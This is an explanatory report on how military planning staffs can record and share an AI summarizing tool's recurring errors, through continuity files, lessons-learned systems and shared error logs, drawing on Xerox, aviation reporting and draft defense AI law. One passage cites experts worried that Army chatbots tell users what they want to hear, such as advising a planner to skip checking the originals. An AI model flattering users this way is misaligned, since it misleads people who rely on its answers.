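The results may not apply to a military staff. A young doctor gets plenty of practice by handing over patients almost every day, while an officer hands over a post once every two or three years. The doctor usually comes back to the same ward and can answer questions, but the captain may be in Korea. The doctor's handover is also mainly about particular patients, whose condition the next shift can check at the bedside, while the captain has to describe an error that may not occur again for weeks.

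The last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats back what they heard, would still be useful and takes almost no time. If the successor misstates the rule as "check the summaries about river crossings," the captain can correct it immediately.

### An entry in the file, and a test of its reader

The table shows what the captain might write in the continuity file. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
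|---|---|
| Condition | Two or more incoming reports give different locations for the same unit. The summary does not show this, so scan the locations in the report log first. |
| Error | The summary may keep the old location and drop the new one. This happened in 3 of 30 such summaries, so expect most checks to find nothing. |
| Check | Open the original reports and compare their times. If the times don't settle it, radio the unit. |
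| Tool version | September 2026 release, as shown in the tool's settings. |
| Last confirmed | November 12, 2026, by the captain. The bad summary and its source reports are in the same folder. |

The condition leaves out the engineers, the river and the night shift because a successor might mistake any of them for the cause. The figures also matter because the captain needed about 60 working days to collect those 30 cases, and a successor without them may not have time to repeat the work.

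The successor can tell from the version when to stop relying on the entry. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalyzed, an AI gave good advice about 80 percent of the time for 20 moves and then, for one group, only 20 percent of the time. That group's share of good final moves fell from 70 percent to 21 percent over the next five moves, and recovered only to 33 percent over the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not worsen comparably. The players had carried their old habits over to an AI that was effectively a different adviser, and staff could do the same after an update to their tool.

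The entry also records the reason for the rule. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, chains of four people passed along short stories, including one explaining that purple berries were unsafe for certain creatures because they were poisonous to them. The study found that such warnings could turn into new norms as people retold them. A staff that remembers only "never trust the locations" cannot tell when the rule has become obsolete.

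A newcomer can read and sign this entry without being able to use it, so the section could test newcomers with planted errors. The captain would take 40 summaries from an old exercise whose unit locations are now known. Ten would have conflicting source reports, and the captain would make sure that five of those ten still gave the old location. The newcomer would then use all 40 summaries to mark units on a map, with the original reports available. Using an old exercise is safer than using live work, where a planted error could end up in a real plan.

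The section learns much more from five planted errors than from one. Someone who doesn't know the rule but notices 30 percent of errors would pass a one-error test 30 percent of the time. If passing requires catching at least four of five errors, that person would pass only 3 percent of the time, while someone who applies the rule correctly nine times out of ten would pass 92 percent of the time. But people look harder when they know they are being tested. If that doubled the noticing rate to 60 percent, about a third of those who didn't know the rule would pass the five-error test.

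The captain should therefore also record which original reports the newcomer opens. A newcomer who is using the rule will open the reports behind the ten summaries with conflicts and few others. If they open the reports behind all 40, they will catch the errors but have not learned when the tool can save time. For a similar reason, Liu recommends measuring performance on correct outputs as well. Liu also recommends measuring how people do before they see the AI's advice, which for the planning section would mean first asking the newcomer to place a few units using only the original reports. A newcomer who can't do that needs help with reading reports before any lesson about the tool.

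The planted errors should not involve engineers or rivers, so that the newcomer has to recognize the condition rather than remember the captain's story. The captain could also plant one error of a different kind, such as a wrong unit name in a summary of reports that agree, to see whether learning one failure pattern has made the newcomer too trusting of everything else.

The newcomer should take one version of the test before reading the entry and another afterwards, since a good result on the second alone might reflect earlier experience. The second test should come in the first week of the overlap, while the captain still has time to explain a missed error. A third, a month after the captain leaves, would show whether the newcomer still makes the check with nobody watching.

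## Lessons-learned systems

A good handover passes the captain's rule to one successor, but other staffs with the same AI tool still don't know that its summaries can misplace a unit when the source reports disagree. An army tries to reach them through a *lessons-learned system*, its formal process for collecting, checking, storing and applying lessons from experience. No published study appears to have tracked an AI tool's failure pattern through such a system. The available evidence comes from audits and interviews about other kinds of lessons, a month-long trial in university laboratories, and official announcements about systems too new to have results.

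### The captain's rule, step by step

If the captain decides to report the rule, the captain can reuse the entry from the continuity file as the observation. American units can enter observations in the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database that the services share.

USAREUR-AF's *TM-40K — Maven Smart System (MSS) Specialist Course Manual* (2026), an unofficial draft for the Army's knowledge managers, suggests what a lesson record might contain. The draft bears the name of the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa but is marked as not for operational use. Its main fields for a lesson include the observation, discussion, recommendation, event that produced the lesson, classification, approval status and review date, but it has no field for the software version. The captain could put the version in the discussion, but a reader two years later might overlook it.

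An analyst then checks the lesson. Ideally, the analyst tests the captain's rule by running the same reports through the same version of the tool several times, since the error appears in only about one such case in ten. If the lesson passes, the system stores it with tags. A later search for the tool's name won't find it if the analyst tagged it only "unit locations."

A lesson might reach other units through a handbook, a newsletter or a briefing before an exercise. The last step is a change in practice, such as a planner in another division opening the original reports after seeing that two of them conflict. NATO calls an observation with a known cause and a recommended remedy a "lesson identified." It becomes a "lesson learned" only after someone has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, confirmed that it works.

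A lesson passes through six steps: observation, submission, checking, storage, distribution and changed practice. If each step succeeded four times in five, only about 26 percent of lessons would complete all six.

### The Army closes its lessons center

The Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL), which Army Times dates to 1985, was the Army's best-known lessons organization for four decades. It ran the Army's lessons program and published guides on subjects from small drones to leader handovers. In February 2026 its *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (2026) still carried news of that program, JLLIS and an Army-wide lessons forum.

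By mid-July the Army had inactivated the center and moved many of its people and functions into a new directorate at Fort Leavenworth (Woode, 2026, *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*). One part of the directorate has lessons-learned management in its title (Stenson, 2026, *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence*), so the work continues in some form.

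Paul Reese, the acting director, told Woode that a single organization can now identify a lesson, make the necessary change and measure whether the change closed the gap. If the directorate does this, it will cover the step that lessons systems most often neglect. Reese was describing what the directorate has the power to do, and its results may take a year or two to appear. One of its first measures of success will be how much faster it recommends changes to the commanding general, which would not show whether a planner in another division had started opening the original reports.

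The directorate also deals mainly with problems that cut across the Army's branches, such as doctrine, training and unit design. A fault in one tool's summaries may seem too minor for the directorate, even though staffs in every branch could be using the tool.

NATO set up its Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon in 2002. In February 2025, NATO and Ukraine opened a joint center in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to draw lessons from Russia's war. These centers mostly study operations and exercises, so their staff would have to divide their attention between an AI tool's errors and subjects such as drones, artillery and logistics.

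### Whether anyone uses the lessons

GAO's review of the American military's lessons programs, *Military Training* (1995), found that units repeated many of the same mistakes in major exercises and operations, and that some of these mistakes could lead to friendly fire. The services did not consistently look for trends in their lessons or follow up to confirm that they had solved a problem. The review is over thirty years old. A repeated mistake also doesn't prove that nobody had read the lesson, since a new crew may know what to do but lack the practice to do it.

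NASA's inspector general reported in 2012 that project managers rarely consulted the agency's lessons-learned system or added to it, even though NASA's rules required them to use it. Ben Connable, a retired Marine officer and defense researcher, told Army Times in June 2026 that military organizations learn from archived information only when somebody studies, teaches and applies it. Hawley's 1992 paper on Patriot is an example of a written warning that nobody acted on in time.

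Sergio Catignani's *Coping with Knowledge* (2014) helps explain why people bypass the formal systems. It uses interviews with British Army personnel to examine how the army learned during the war in Afghanistan. The army had created or reformed several formal learning systems, but Catignani argues that these did not change how it thought about counterinsurgency. Informal networks helped units prepare better for their own deployments, but also hindered learning at higher levels, because each unit could adapt without the army having to reconsider its general approach.

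The captain would face the same choice. The captain could phone a friend in another division and pass on the rule that afternoon, while a formal submission might take months. But the call would reach only one section, and nobody with authority over the tool would learn that it needs fixing.

Heidi Hardt's *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* (2018) examines how the alliance remembers strategic errors despite constant turnover, using interviews and a survey experiment with 120 senior NATO officials in four countries. The officials considered it risky to report such errors through the lessons-learned office and its database. They relied instead on personal contacts, private notes and conversations during exercises. NATO remembered some errors this way, but a handful of people held much of that knowledge and could take it with them when they left.

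A misplaced engineer company is far less embarrassing than a strategic error in Afghanistan, so a planning section may be less afraid to report it. Still, when officials avoid the lessons-learned system, it contains less than the organization has experienced. A newcomer who searches it and finds nothing about an AI tool could wrongly conclude that the tool has no known faults.

### Repeated failures at a space research center

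The most detailed recent study concerns software development rather than AI use. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research center. The department supports about 15 space missions, and the researchers chose it because they expected such a high-stakes organization to learn systematically from its failures.

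The study found no structured process for recording lessons. Eight of the ten engineers said it was informal and left to the individual, and half said the lessons went unrecorded. What people did write down was scattered among an issue tracker, meeting notes, research papers and a wiki. One engineer said people usually couldn't find a document unless somebody sent them the link.

All ten interviewees reported seeing the same kinds of failure more than once. In one case, a distressed project manager called the department's most senior engineer because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognized the fault at once because the department had found a fix three months earlier, but the people who needed the fix didn't know about it. Everyone interviewed named this engineer as the person to ask, so the department depended on one person's memory, much as a planning section might depend on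 the captain's.

Six of the ten described losing knowledge when people left. One said someone joined and someone left every six months. Another had come to work with a senior colleague, who left soon afterward and took most of the relevant knowledge with them. All ten blamed a lack of time, although one admitted this was a poor excuse because learning from failures would save time.

Written lessons sometimes worked. One team had a recurring problem that stopped after the team wrote down what to do and what to avoid, and an engineer credited the newcomers who had followed the instructions. The engineers also believed that colleagues who built satellite hardware kept a record of typical faults because hardware mistakes cost more to fix. By the same reasoning, staffs will probably record an AI tool's errors most carefully where a mistake has serious consequences, such as in targeting, and least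 carefully in routine summaries.

The researchers also conducted five interviews at four other organizations, in defense, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, and heard much the same. Two of the ten engineers at the space center co-authored the study but did not analyze the interviews. The study's main limitation is that it is based on what engineers remembered and believed. The researchers didn't measure how often failures recurred, so they can't show how much of the problem came from turnover rather than lack of time or poor records.

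### Why AI failure patterns are a poor fit

A lesson about an AI tool may expire when the developer replaces the model, whereas a lesson about crossing a river under fire can stay useful for decades. Even if the planning section's members share the errors they notice, they may need seven weeks to collect the three that suggest a pattern. The table uses invented review times to show how many weeks the lesson would then remain useful if the error lasted exactly as long as one version of the tool.

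| Life of the version | One-week review | Twelve-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 5 weeks | None |
| 26 weeks | 18 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 44 weeks | 33 weeks |

If a version lasts 13 weeks and the review takes 12, other units would get the lesson six weeks after the error had disappeared and might spend hours on useless checks. But an update may leave the error in place, so an analyst should not delete the lesson just because the version has changed. The captain's original reports would be a good test for each new version.

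Review can also make a lesson too general. An analyst writing for the whole Army might turn the captain's rule into advice to verify AI summaries against their sources. The advice is correct but omits the rule's condition, so a planner would have to check 200 summaries instead of 10. The space center's engineers had a similar difficulty with their organization's software guideline, which ran to 150 to 200 pages and contained more rules than anyone could remember.

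A lesson can also be too specific. One of those engineers complained that colleagues fixed each problem only for the case in front of them, so it came back in a slightly different form. A warning about engineer companies at river crossings would have this flaw. Somebody has to understand the error well enough to tell the condition that causes it from the incidental details. An analyst who never used the tool may need the captain's help to do this, and the captain may have moved by the time the analyst calls.

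Classification is another obstacle. The best evidence for the rule is the bad summary itself, which in a real operation would contain secret unit positions. If the captain files it on a secret network, people who use the same model on an unclassified one can't read it. The captain could rewrite the example with invented units, which takes time but keeps the condition that made the tool fail. However, an enemy who learned that conflicting reports confuse the tool might try to plant a false one. The Army may therefore reasonably want to restrict even the rewritten example, although that would hide the rule from some of the people who need it.

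Finally, the captain has to admit that the section planned from a wrong summary without checking it. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) cites a 2017 study of military officers in which close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing by damaging the officers' relationship with their supervisors. It also cites a more recent study that found the opposite when monitoring was meant to help employees develop. The effect may therefore depend on what people think their superiors will do with the information. A submission form could cover only the tool's error and leave out who relied on it. This would probably bring in more reports, but it would hide why several people in a row had believed a bad summary.

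### Patterns that one unit would rarely see

Despite these problems, a central system can identify recurring errors that a single unit would probably see too rarely to recognize. If a different error occurs in 1 summary out of 10,000, the planning section, which reads 120 summaries a day and notices 30 percent of errors, would notice it about once every 278 working days. In a year of 230 working days, the section would have about a 5 percent chance of noticing it at least three times, even if everyone shared what they saw.

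Now suppose fifty similar sections use the same tool. The chance that at least one notices three such errors within the year is about 93 percent. If that section works out the pattern and submits it, the other forty-nine can learn a rule that nearly all of them would have missed. Pooling records of single errors would be faster still, because no single section would need to see all three.

The central office could also do checks that no section has time for. If fifty sections each checked 300 ordinary summaries for unknown faults, they would examine 15,000 in all, while one office could examine 300 and send everyone the result. It would also be better able than a captain to persuade the developer to fix any faults it found.

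This works only if the sections use the same version for similar work. A central system can also spread a false rule as easily as a true one. If a handbook repeated the major's ban on using the tool for bridges, fifty sections would stop using it for a task it can do. Checking lessons before release might catch this mistake, but it also delays them. A reasonable compromise would be to release urgent lessons quickly, labeled as unconfirmed, and withdraw any that fail a test.

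### Searching old lessons with a language model

The Army is now trying to make its lessons easier to find with a language-model tool called VICTOR. U.S. Army Combined Arms Command's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes a mobile application that answers soldiers' questions from doctrine and lessons learned, so they don't have to search several systems. NDTV's *US Army Tests AI Chatbot To Guide Soldiers On Battlefield Decisions*, which relies on a WIRED report, describes VICTOR as a discussion forum combined with a chatbot that links its answers to other service members' contributions.

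VICTOR was still a prototype in August 2026. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reported that the Army had identified more than 1,600 databases for it, was just starting to load them, and planned to begin releasing the tool in October. In its announcement, the Army said that the first users were testing VICTOR but gave no figures on how often its answers were correct or complete.

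Reese told an AFCEA conference that a planned feature would give each soldier a profile. When a soldier moved to another theater, the system would update the profile and offer lessons for the new place. If the profile also listed the AI tools that the soldier's new unit used, the captain's successor could receive the rule on arrival without knowing to ask for it.

The closest evidence from actual use comes from a trial outside the military, reported in *CHOIR* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot that answered questions from a research group's own documents, and four university laboratories used it for a month in the summer of 2025. Laboratories resemble military staffs in that students leave and newcomers need to know what those students knew. Members asked 107 questions, and the chatbot answered 45 (42 percent) from the documents. Most of the other 62 exposed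 gaps in what the laboratories had written down.

A gap in the documents is useful information if the person who maintains them sees it. In three of the laboratories, people mostly asked the chatbot questions in private messages. Some students feared looking stupid, and others didn't want to bother anyone. Students could pass a question on to colleagues, but they shared only 11 of their 95 questions. Two of the directors wondered whether anyone was using the chatbot. In the fourth laboratory, the students asked all 14 of their questions in a public channel. Its director, who had started with almost no documents, wrote more than half of the words the four laboratories added to their documents that month.

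Few students tried to add what they knew. Three proposed five changes in total, and others worried that a mistaken answer would stay in the records and mislead people. Some thought their experience was too specific to be worth recording. A lieutenant who has seen an AI tool fail twice may have the same doubts, although a record of those two failures could be what another unit needs to confirm a pattern.

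The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot worked better than an ordinary wiki. One laboratory's director co-wrote the study. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether newcomers made fewer mistakes, which is what a planning section would most want to know.

*Hivemind* is at a much earlier stage. Sundaresan proposes that each person's AI assistant keep a memory of that person's decisions and reasons, and that assistants query one another's memories with their owners' permission. A central server would route the questions without storing the knowledge. In one test, the prototype answered a question about a "compound registry" correctly from a colleague's notes on "drug discovery," which suggests the design could connect units that use different names for the same fault. The prototype passed all nine tests, but these were scripted checks on one computer with three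 invented users. Sundaresan did not measure the benefit to real organizations.

The design also has a particular weakness for units that rotate, because the knowledge stays in each person's own store and colleagues can't reach it when that person's device is offline. If the captain leaves and the Army closes the captain's account, the section loses access to the knowledge stored there. A central archive avoids this, though people may be less willing to contribute to it.

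All these tools mainly help people who have a question, and the nine members of the planning section who don't know about the locations wouldn't know to ask. The lesson would help them more as a warning that appears in the summarizing tool whenever two source reports disagree.

A search tool built on a language model can also omit or distort the lesson it finds. It could reduce the captain's entry to "unit locations may be wrong" and lose the condition that made the rule useful. If the archive holds both an old lesson and its correction, the tool might present only the old lesson, which is the same kind of error the captain reported. Some experts quoted in Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) also worried about chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A planner who asks whether it is safe to skip the originals tonight might therefore be told yes.

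Links to sources help only if the reader opens them and knows enough to judge them. During the CHOIR trial, a student noticed that the chatbot had given the wrong code for a required course, and corrected it. A newcomer who didn't know the code would probably have accepted the answer. Sundaresan similarly notes about *Hivemind* that naming the colleague who supplied an answer doesn't show that the answer is correct.

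The unofficial Maven draft warns that a lessons repository can fail unnoticed by storing incomplete lessons, sending lessons to the wrong people or returning outdated guidance. After every update, the people who run the repository could test it with a fixed set of questions whose answers they already know. For the captain's rule, they would check that the answer includes the condition, the method of checking and the tool's version. They would also learn which questions the search tool tends to get wrong, but they rotate too, so that knowledge could leave with them. The draft tells knowledge managers to ask, for every design decision, whether their replacement could understand, maintain and extend the system after a two-week handover.

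## Shared error logs

An *error log* is a shared, searchable record of individual tool errors, kept by the tool's users. The captain can log the bad summary about the engineer company without the rule that a formal lesson needs for an analyst to approve, and colleagues can read the entry the same day. Nobody seems to have published results from a military staff's log of errors in a language-model tool. The closest evidence comes from copier repair, aviation and a few studies of people who build or use AI systems.

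### One bad summary, written down

The table shows a possible entry for the captain's first error. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Two reports on the engineer company, both attached. One, sent at 4:50 a.m., puts it on the west bank of the river. The other, sent at 5:40, puts it on the east bank. |
| Output | The 11:20 a.m. summary, which puts the company on the west bank. |
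| Correct answer | East bank. |
| Condition | Suspected: the reports disagreed about the location. |
| Tool version | September 2026 release. |
| Consequence | The section planned a task for the company on the west bank and lost two hours redoing it. |
| Check that caught it | The company radioed its position. Comparing the times on the two reports would have caught the error sooner. |

Software could record the input, the output and the tool's version when a planner presses a button beside the summary. The planner would then add the correct answer and brief notes for the rest of the entry. The correct answer matters most later, because without it nobody can test whether a new version gets the case right.

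The captain marks the condition as suspected because a single error fits several explanations. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose narrowing these down by pairing each failure with a similar success, ideally one that differs in a single relevant respect. The captain might add a summary that correctly located another engineer company at the same river, where the reports agreed. This pair is weak evidence that the conflict between the reports caused the error, since the tool would get most river summaries right even if rivers did cause errors. The captain would need a couple of dozen such successes to be fairly sure.

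Li and Zhao also advise people to record which fact they misjudged, not just which action to avoid. A newcomer who reads "check whether the reports agree" can apply it to a situation nobody has logged. The entry "Don't use the tool at river crossings" is wrong and doesn't help in other situations. They predict that novices will do better with the first kind of entry, but they have not tested this or any other part of their framework.

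### Sorting, confirming and the work involved

A log collects different people's observations, but somebody still has to notice which ones describe the same failure. One planner may have written "wrong bank of the river," another "old location" and a third "ignored the second report." A sergeant could read the new entries once a week and group them. A language model could suggest groups, though it might put all the entries about rivers together and separate those about conflicting reports.

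The sergeant can then confirm the pattern by running the logged reports through the tool again. The 29 checks would take the captain about 58 working days, but a script could do them in minutes. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same reports, the sergeant would need 29 different pairs of conflicting reports, and could make them by changing the units, places and times. Until the error has recurred, the rule should appear in the log as unconfirmed.

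Busy staffs may object to the extra work, most of which is sorting and confirming reports. The section receives about 138 bad summaries in a year of 230 working days and notices about 41 of them. At three minutes per report, reporting those 41 takes about two hours a year for all twelve people together. If the sergeant spends an hour a week sorting and confirming the reports, the total comes to 48 hours a year. If a missed error wastes two hours on average, as the first one did, the log saves as much time as it takes once it prevents 24 of the 138, or about one in six. Many missed errors won't waste any time, so the true threshold is probably higher. The tool also makes other kinds of error, which add both reports and savings.

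### What the number of reports leaves out

Suppose another staff's log has 12 reports from 2,400 uses of a tool, which suggests an error rate of 0.5 percent. If people reported only one error in four, the tool made 48 errors, a rate of 2 percent.

Trends in the log can mislead even more. Suppose the developer improves that tool, so that it makes 32 errors in the next 2,400 uses. In the same period, a new commander encourages reporting, and people report half the errors. The log receives 16 reports, a third more than before, although the tool made a third fewer errors. Anyone judging the tool by its log would conclude that the update had made it worse.

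The staff can estimate the real error rate by picking outputs at random and checking each one against its sources. If 4 of 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 2 percent, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent. That is still more informative than the number of reports, which depends on how many errors people notice and are willing to write down.

A staff can also estimate how many kinds of error it has not found yet. Suppose two people review the tool separately. One finds 20 kinds of error and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If the second reviewer's 15 are also half of all the kinds there are, the total is 30. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10. The reviewers have found 25 kinds between them, so about five remain. Biologists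 estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that whether an error is on one list has no bearing on whether it is on the other. This often fails because some errors are obvious and both reviewers find them. Suppose the tool has 75 kinds of error, 9 obvious and 66 obscure. Both reviewers find all 9 obvious kinds. The first also finds 11 obscure kinds and the second finds 6, and by chance one obscure kind is on both lists. The counts are again 20, 15 and 10, so the formula gives 30, and the staff would think they had five kinds left to find when they had 50. But if one reviewer studies logistics summaries and the other intelligence summaries, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

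A quiet log is also hard to interpret. The arithmetic behind the captain's 300 clean checks applies to 300 consecutive cases that reveal no new kind of error, but Li and Zhao warn that it holds only if the work stays the same and people keep reporting. When people stop reporting, the tool can appear to have run out of new failures, which Li and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability." If a new chief of staff reacts angrily to errors, people might stop logging them within a week.

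### Copier technicians and Eureka

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied the company's copier technicians and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The manuals didn't cover many of the faults the technicians encountered, so they told each other stories about difficult repairs. In one case, a technician and a specialist spent hours on a machine whose error codes didn't fit its behavior. They traded stories about other machines until they worked out what was wrong.

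The stories also earned the technicians respect. Technicians usually worked alone, so colleagues learned of a clever repair only if whoever made it told them. In a passage quoted by Books in Progress, Orr adds that technicians wanted the information to circulate because a team shared responsibility for its calls. Similarly, when a planner catches a bad summary, nobody else knows about it, and the whole section benefits if others can do the same.

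Xerox later built a database of repair tips called Eureka. Technicians wrote the tips, experienced colleagues checked them, and each tip carried its author's name. According to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*, the company judged each district against the others, and the technicians at first said they didn't want to share. The chance to brag to colleagues around the world helped persuade them.

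The measured savings were useful but modest. destinationCRM reports that technicians in a 1995 French pilot saved an average of 5 percent of their time when they used Eureka to diagnose a problem, and 5 percent of spending on parts. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, who worked on Eureka at Xerox, put the savings at about 10 percent. Even the lower figure is a lot of money for a company with more than a million service calls a month, but the estimates differ by a factor of two, so they are a weak basis for predicting what a military staff would gain.

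KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* describes technicians in Brazil who were about to replace a $40,000 color copier when they found a tip from Canada that recommended replacing a 90-cent connector. The repair worked, and the tip went back to manufacturing so that Xerox could fix the problem at its source. This is one success, presumably chosen because it was striking, but it shows that a shared log can reach people who would never have talked to the person who knew the answer. A unit needs this when that person has rotated out.

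As the collection grew, near-duplicate tips made it harder for technicians to use. An AI error log would have the same problem, since twelve people will report one failure pattern many times. The log keeper could merge the reports into one entry for readers but keep the originals, which show how often the error recurs and under what conditions.

Units may also expect too much from a database. Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* compares Orr's study with a later management account of Xerox. Orr described technicians' knowledge as oral, improvised and social, while the later account presented it as something a company could store, count and audit. Cox attributes the change largely to Xerox's need to rebrand itself and sell a product. The captain's rule fits into a database field, but the sergeant's sense that a unit has stood still too long might come across better in a story. A section with a log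 should therefore still give people time to talk about odd results.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

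The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report with questions. They then remove the names and put a selection of reports in a public database. They also send alerts to people who can fix a hazard.

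In return, the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

The system's limits resemble those of any log. NASA does not verify most reports, and it warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. It receives around 100,000 reports a year, far too many for its analysts to study each one closely.

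A planner who admits that the section relied on an unchecked summary gets no such immunity. Li and Zhao see a general conflict, in which an organization needs honest accounts of failure but people are less willing to give them once they become permanent records that superiors can trace to a person.

They suggest deciding separately who may read the original account and who may read the general rule, and keeping both apart from disciplinary and performance records. In the captain's case, the whole Army could see the condition and the check, while only the log keeper saw the consequence. Anonymous reporting makes follow-up difficult, and the log keeper may need to ask what else was in the reports. NASA's practice of asking first and then removing the name would also work for a military log.

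Xerox put technicians' names on their tips, which made sense because the tips described successes. NASA removes names from its reports, which also makes sense because pilots mostly describe lapses. A log entry about an AI tool often includes both a success and a lapse, since someone relied on a bad output and someone caught it. The log could let people put their names on the errors they catch and report their own lapses anonymously.

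### Reports about AI systems

Before testing written warnings about an AI's weak spots, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues studied where such warnings could come from. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), they asked ordinary people to describe how or why a model had failed. Their program, Deblinder, helps developers group hundreds or thousands of these descriptions and check whether a suspected pattern is real. Ten AI practitioners discussed the idea and tried the program, and gathering more data on the weak spots they found improved the model's performance.

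This predates today's language-model tools and was designed for developers, who can retrain a model. A planning section can't, but it can use the same reports to decide what to check while it waits for a fix. However, the study did not test whether users made better decisions after reading each other's reports.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues studied something closer to a shared error log in *Expanding Explainability* (2021). They interviewed 29 people about an imagined tool that recommended a price to a software salesperson. Beside the recommendation, the screen showed which colleagues had received similar advice, when they received it, what they did with it and why. Participants found this history useful for judging when to follow the AI. They also raised concerns about privacy, bias and having too much to read.

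A summarizing tool could show a planner that three colleagues had opened the original reports in similar cases and that one had found a wrong location. This would pass on a habit without anyone having to write a rule. But it could just as easily pass on the major's needless ban on using the tool for bridges, because the screen would show that nobody had used it for bridges in two years. The history should therefore include the outcome of each decision, when the section knows it. The study used an invented scenario, so it can't show whether real users would decide better.

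Software can't yet keep such a log on its own. It would miss failures that leave no trace in a transcript, like the one in *MonitrLLM*. The agent in *DeepEdu-F* kept failing in similar ways even though it drew lessons from its own mistakes.

### What American defense law requires

The Pentagon does not appear to have any legal duty to log ordinary AI errors. In June 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, said that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026, in force since December 2025, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to LawAI, and a cybersecurity policy for AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Neither requirement would give planners a record of the errors other users have seen.

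The May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. One official would receive the reports, look for recurring failures and issue guidance and alerts.

The captain's error would probably qualify, because the draft covers events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A staff that thinks its engineers are on the west bank might order artillery fire on the east bank, where they actually are. A misspelled unit name would probably not qualify, although a pattern of such small errors can reveal a larger fault. The official would sort each incident by whether it needs a response across the department, within one program or only locally. The draft requires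 a documented plan of correction only for incidents that need a department-wide response, and a single misplaced company in an exercise could easily be classed as local.

The draft calls for sharing lessons "as appropriate" and for an annual report to Congress with counts and trends, but it doesn't require a database that planners can search. The captain could file a report and the planners in another division might never hear about it.

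The draft borrows some of aviation's protections, calling for reporting without punishment and barring retaliation against people who report in good faith. But the ban covers only action taken "on the basis of that report alone," and Wiley's analysis warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The Army could still act if it learned from another source that the section had relied on an unchecked summary. The reports would also go to an official of the same department that writes the captain's evaluations, whereas pilots send theirs to NASA.

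The proposal was not law in mid-October, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the committee had approved the bill with the reporting program in it. The House later passed its defense bill 216 to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills on October 15, when the Senate's version had come only from its armed services committee.

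Other proposals are at an earlier stage. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to report security incidents to the department within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). These reports would come from the companies, which might never learn that a model drops locations unless a user reported it. A House bill, the *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act*, went to committee on August 31 (FastDemocracy, 2026). Democratic lawmakers have also written to defense officials about whether faulty AI contributed to errors in military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

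The reporting program would need staff, and the draft law doesn't name an office to run it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported from a GAO review that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, so one report per hundred users per year would come to 17,000 reports. If that office handled them with three people, each would have to sort more than 20 per working day.

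For now, a planning section that wants a log will have to keep its own. It can use a shared spreadsheet on the right network, and it could submit the entries if the reporting program becomes law.

### Warnings on the screen and tests for the next version

An on-screen warning would reach the nine planners who have no reason to search the log. Once the section has confirmed the pattern, software could compare the locations in incoming reports and show the warning whenever two of them conflict. Newcomers would then benefit from the captain's rule on their first day, even if nobody had told them about it.

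The warning has to be quick to check. Reports conflict in 1 summary in 20, so the section would see about six warnings a day, and on average fewer than one of these would concern a wrong location. People soon learn to click past a warning that is usually unnecessary. If each warning showed both locations and the times of the reports, the planner could check it in a few seconds.

Some patterns won't work as warnings because software can't detect when they apply. A program can tell that two locations differ, but it would struggle to judge whether a company has stood still too long for its task. Warnings can also lead people to rely more on outputs without warnings, as participants seem to have done in Cabrera and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

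Each entry that includes a correct answer can also become a test. Before the section starts using a new version, a script would run the logged reports through it and compare its locations with the true ones. Software engineers routinely do this and call it regression testing. As with the captain's checks, 29 correct results in a row on different conflicts would suggest that the error rate is below the old 1 in 10, and about 300 would suggest a rate below 1 in 100. The section could then switch off the warning but keep the test, since a later version might bring the error back.

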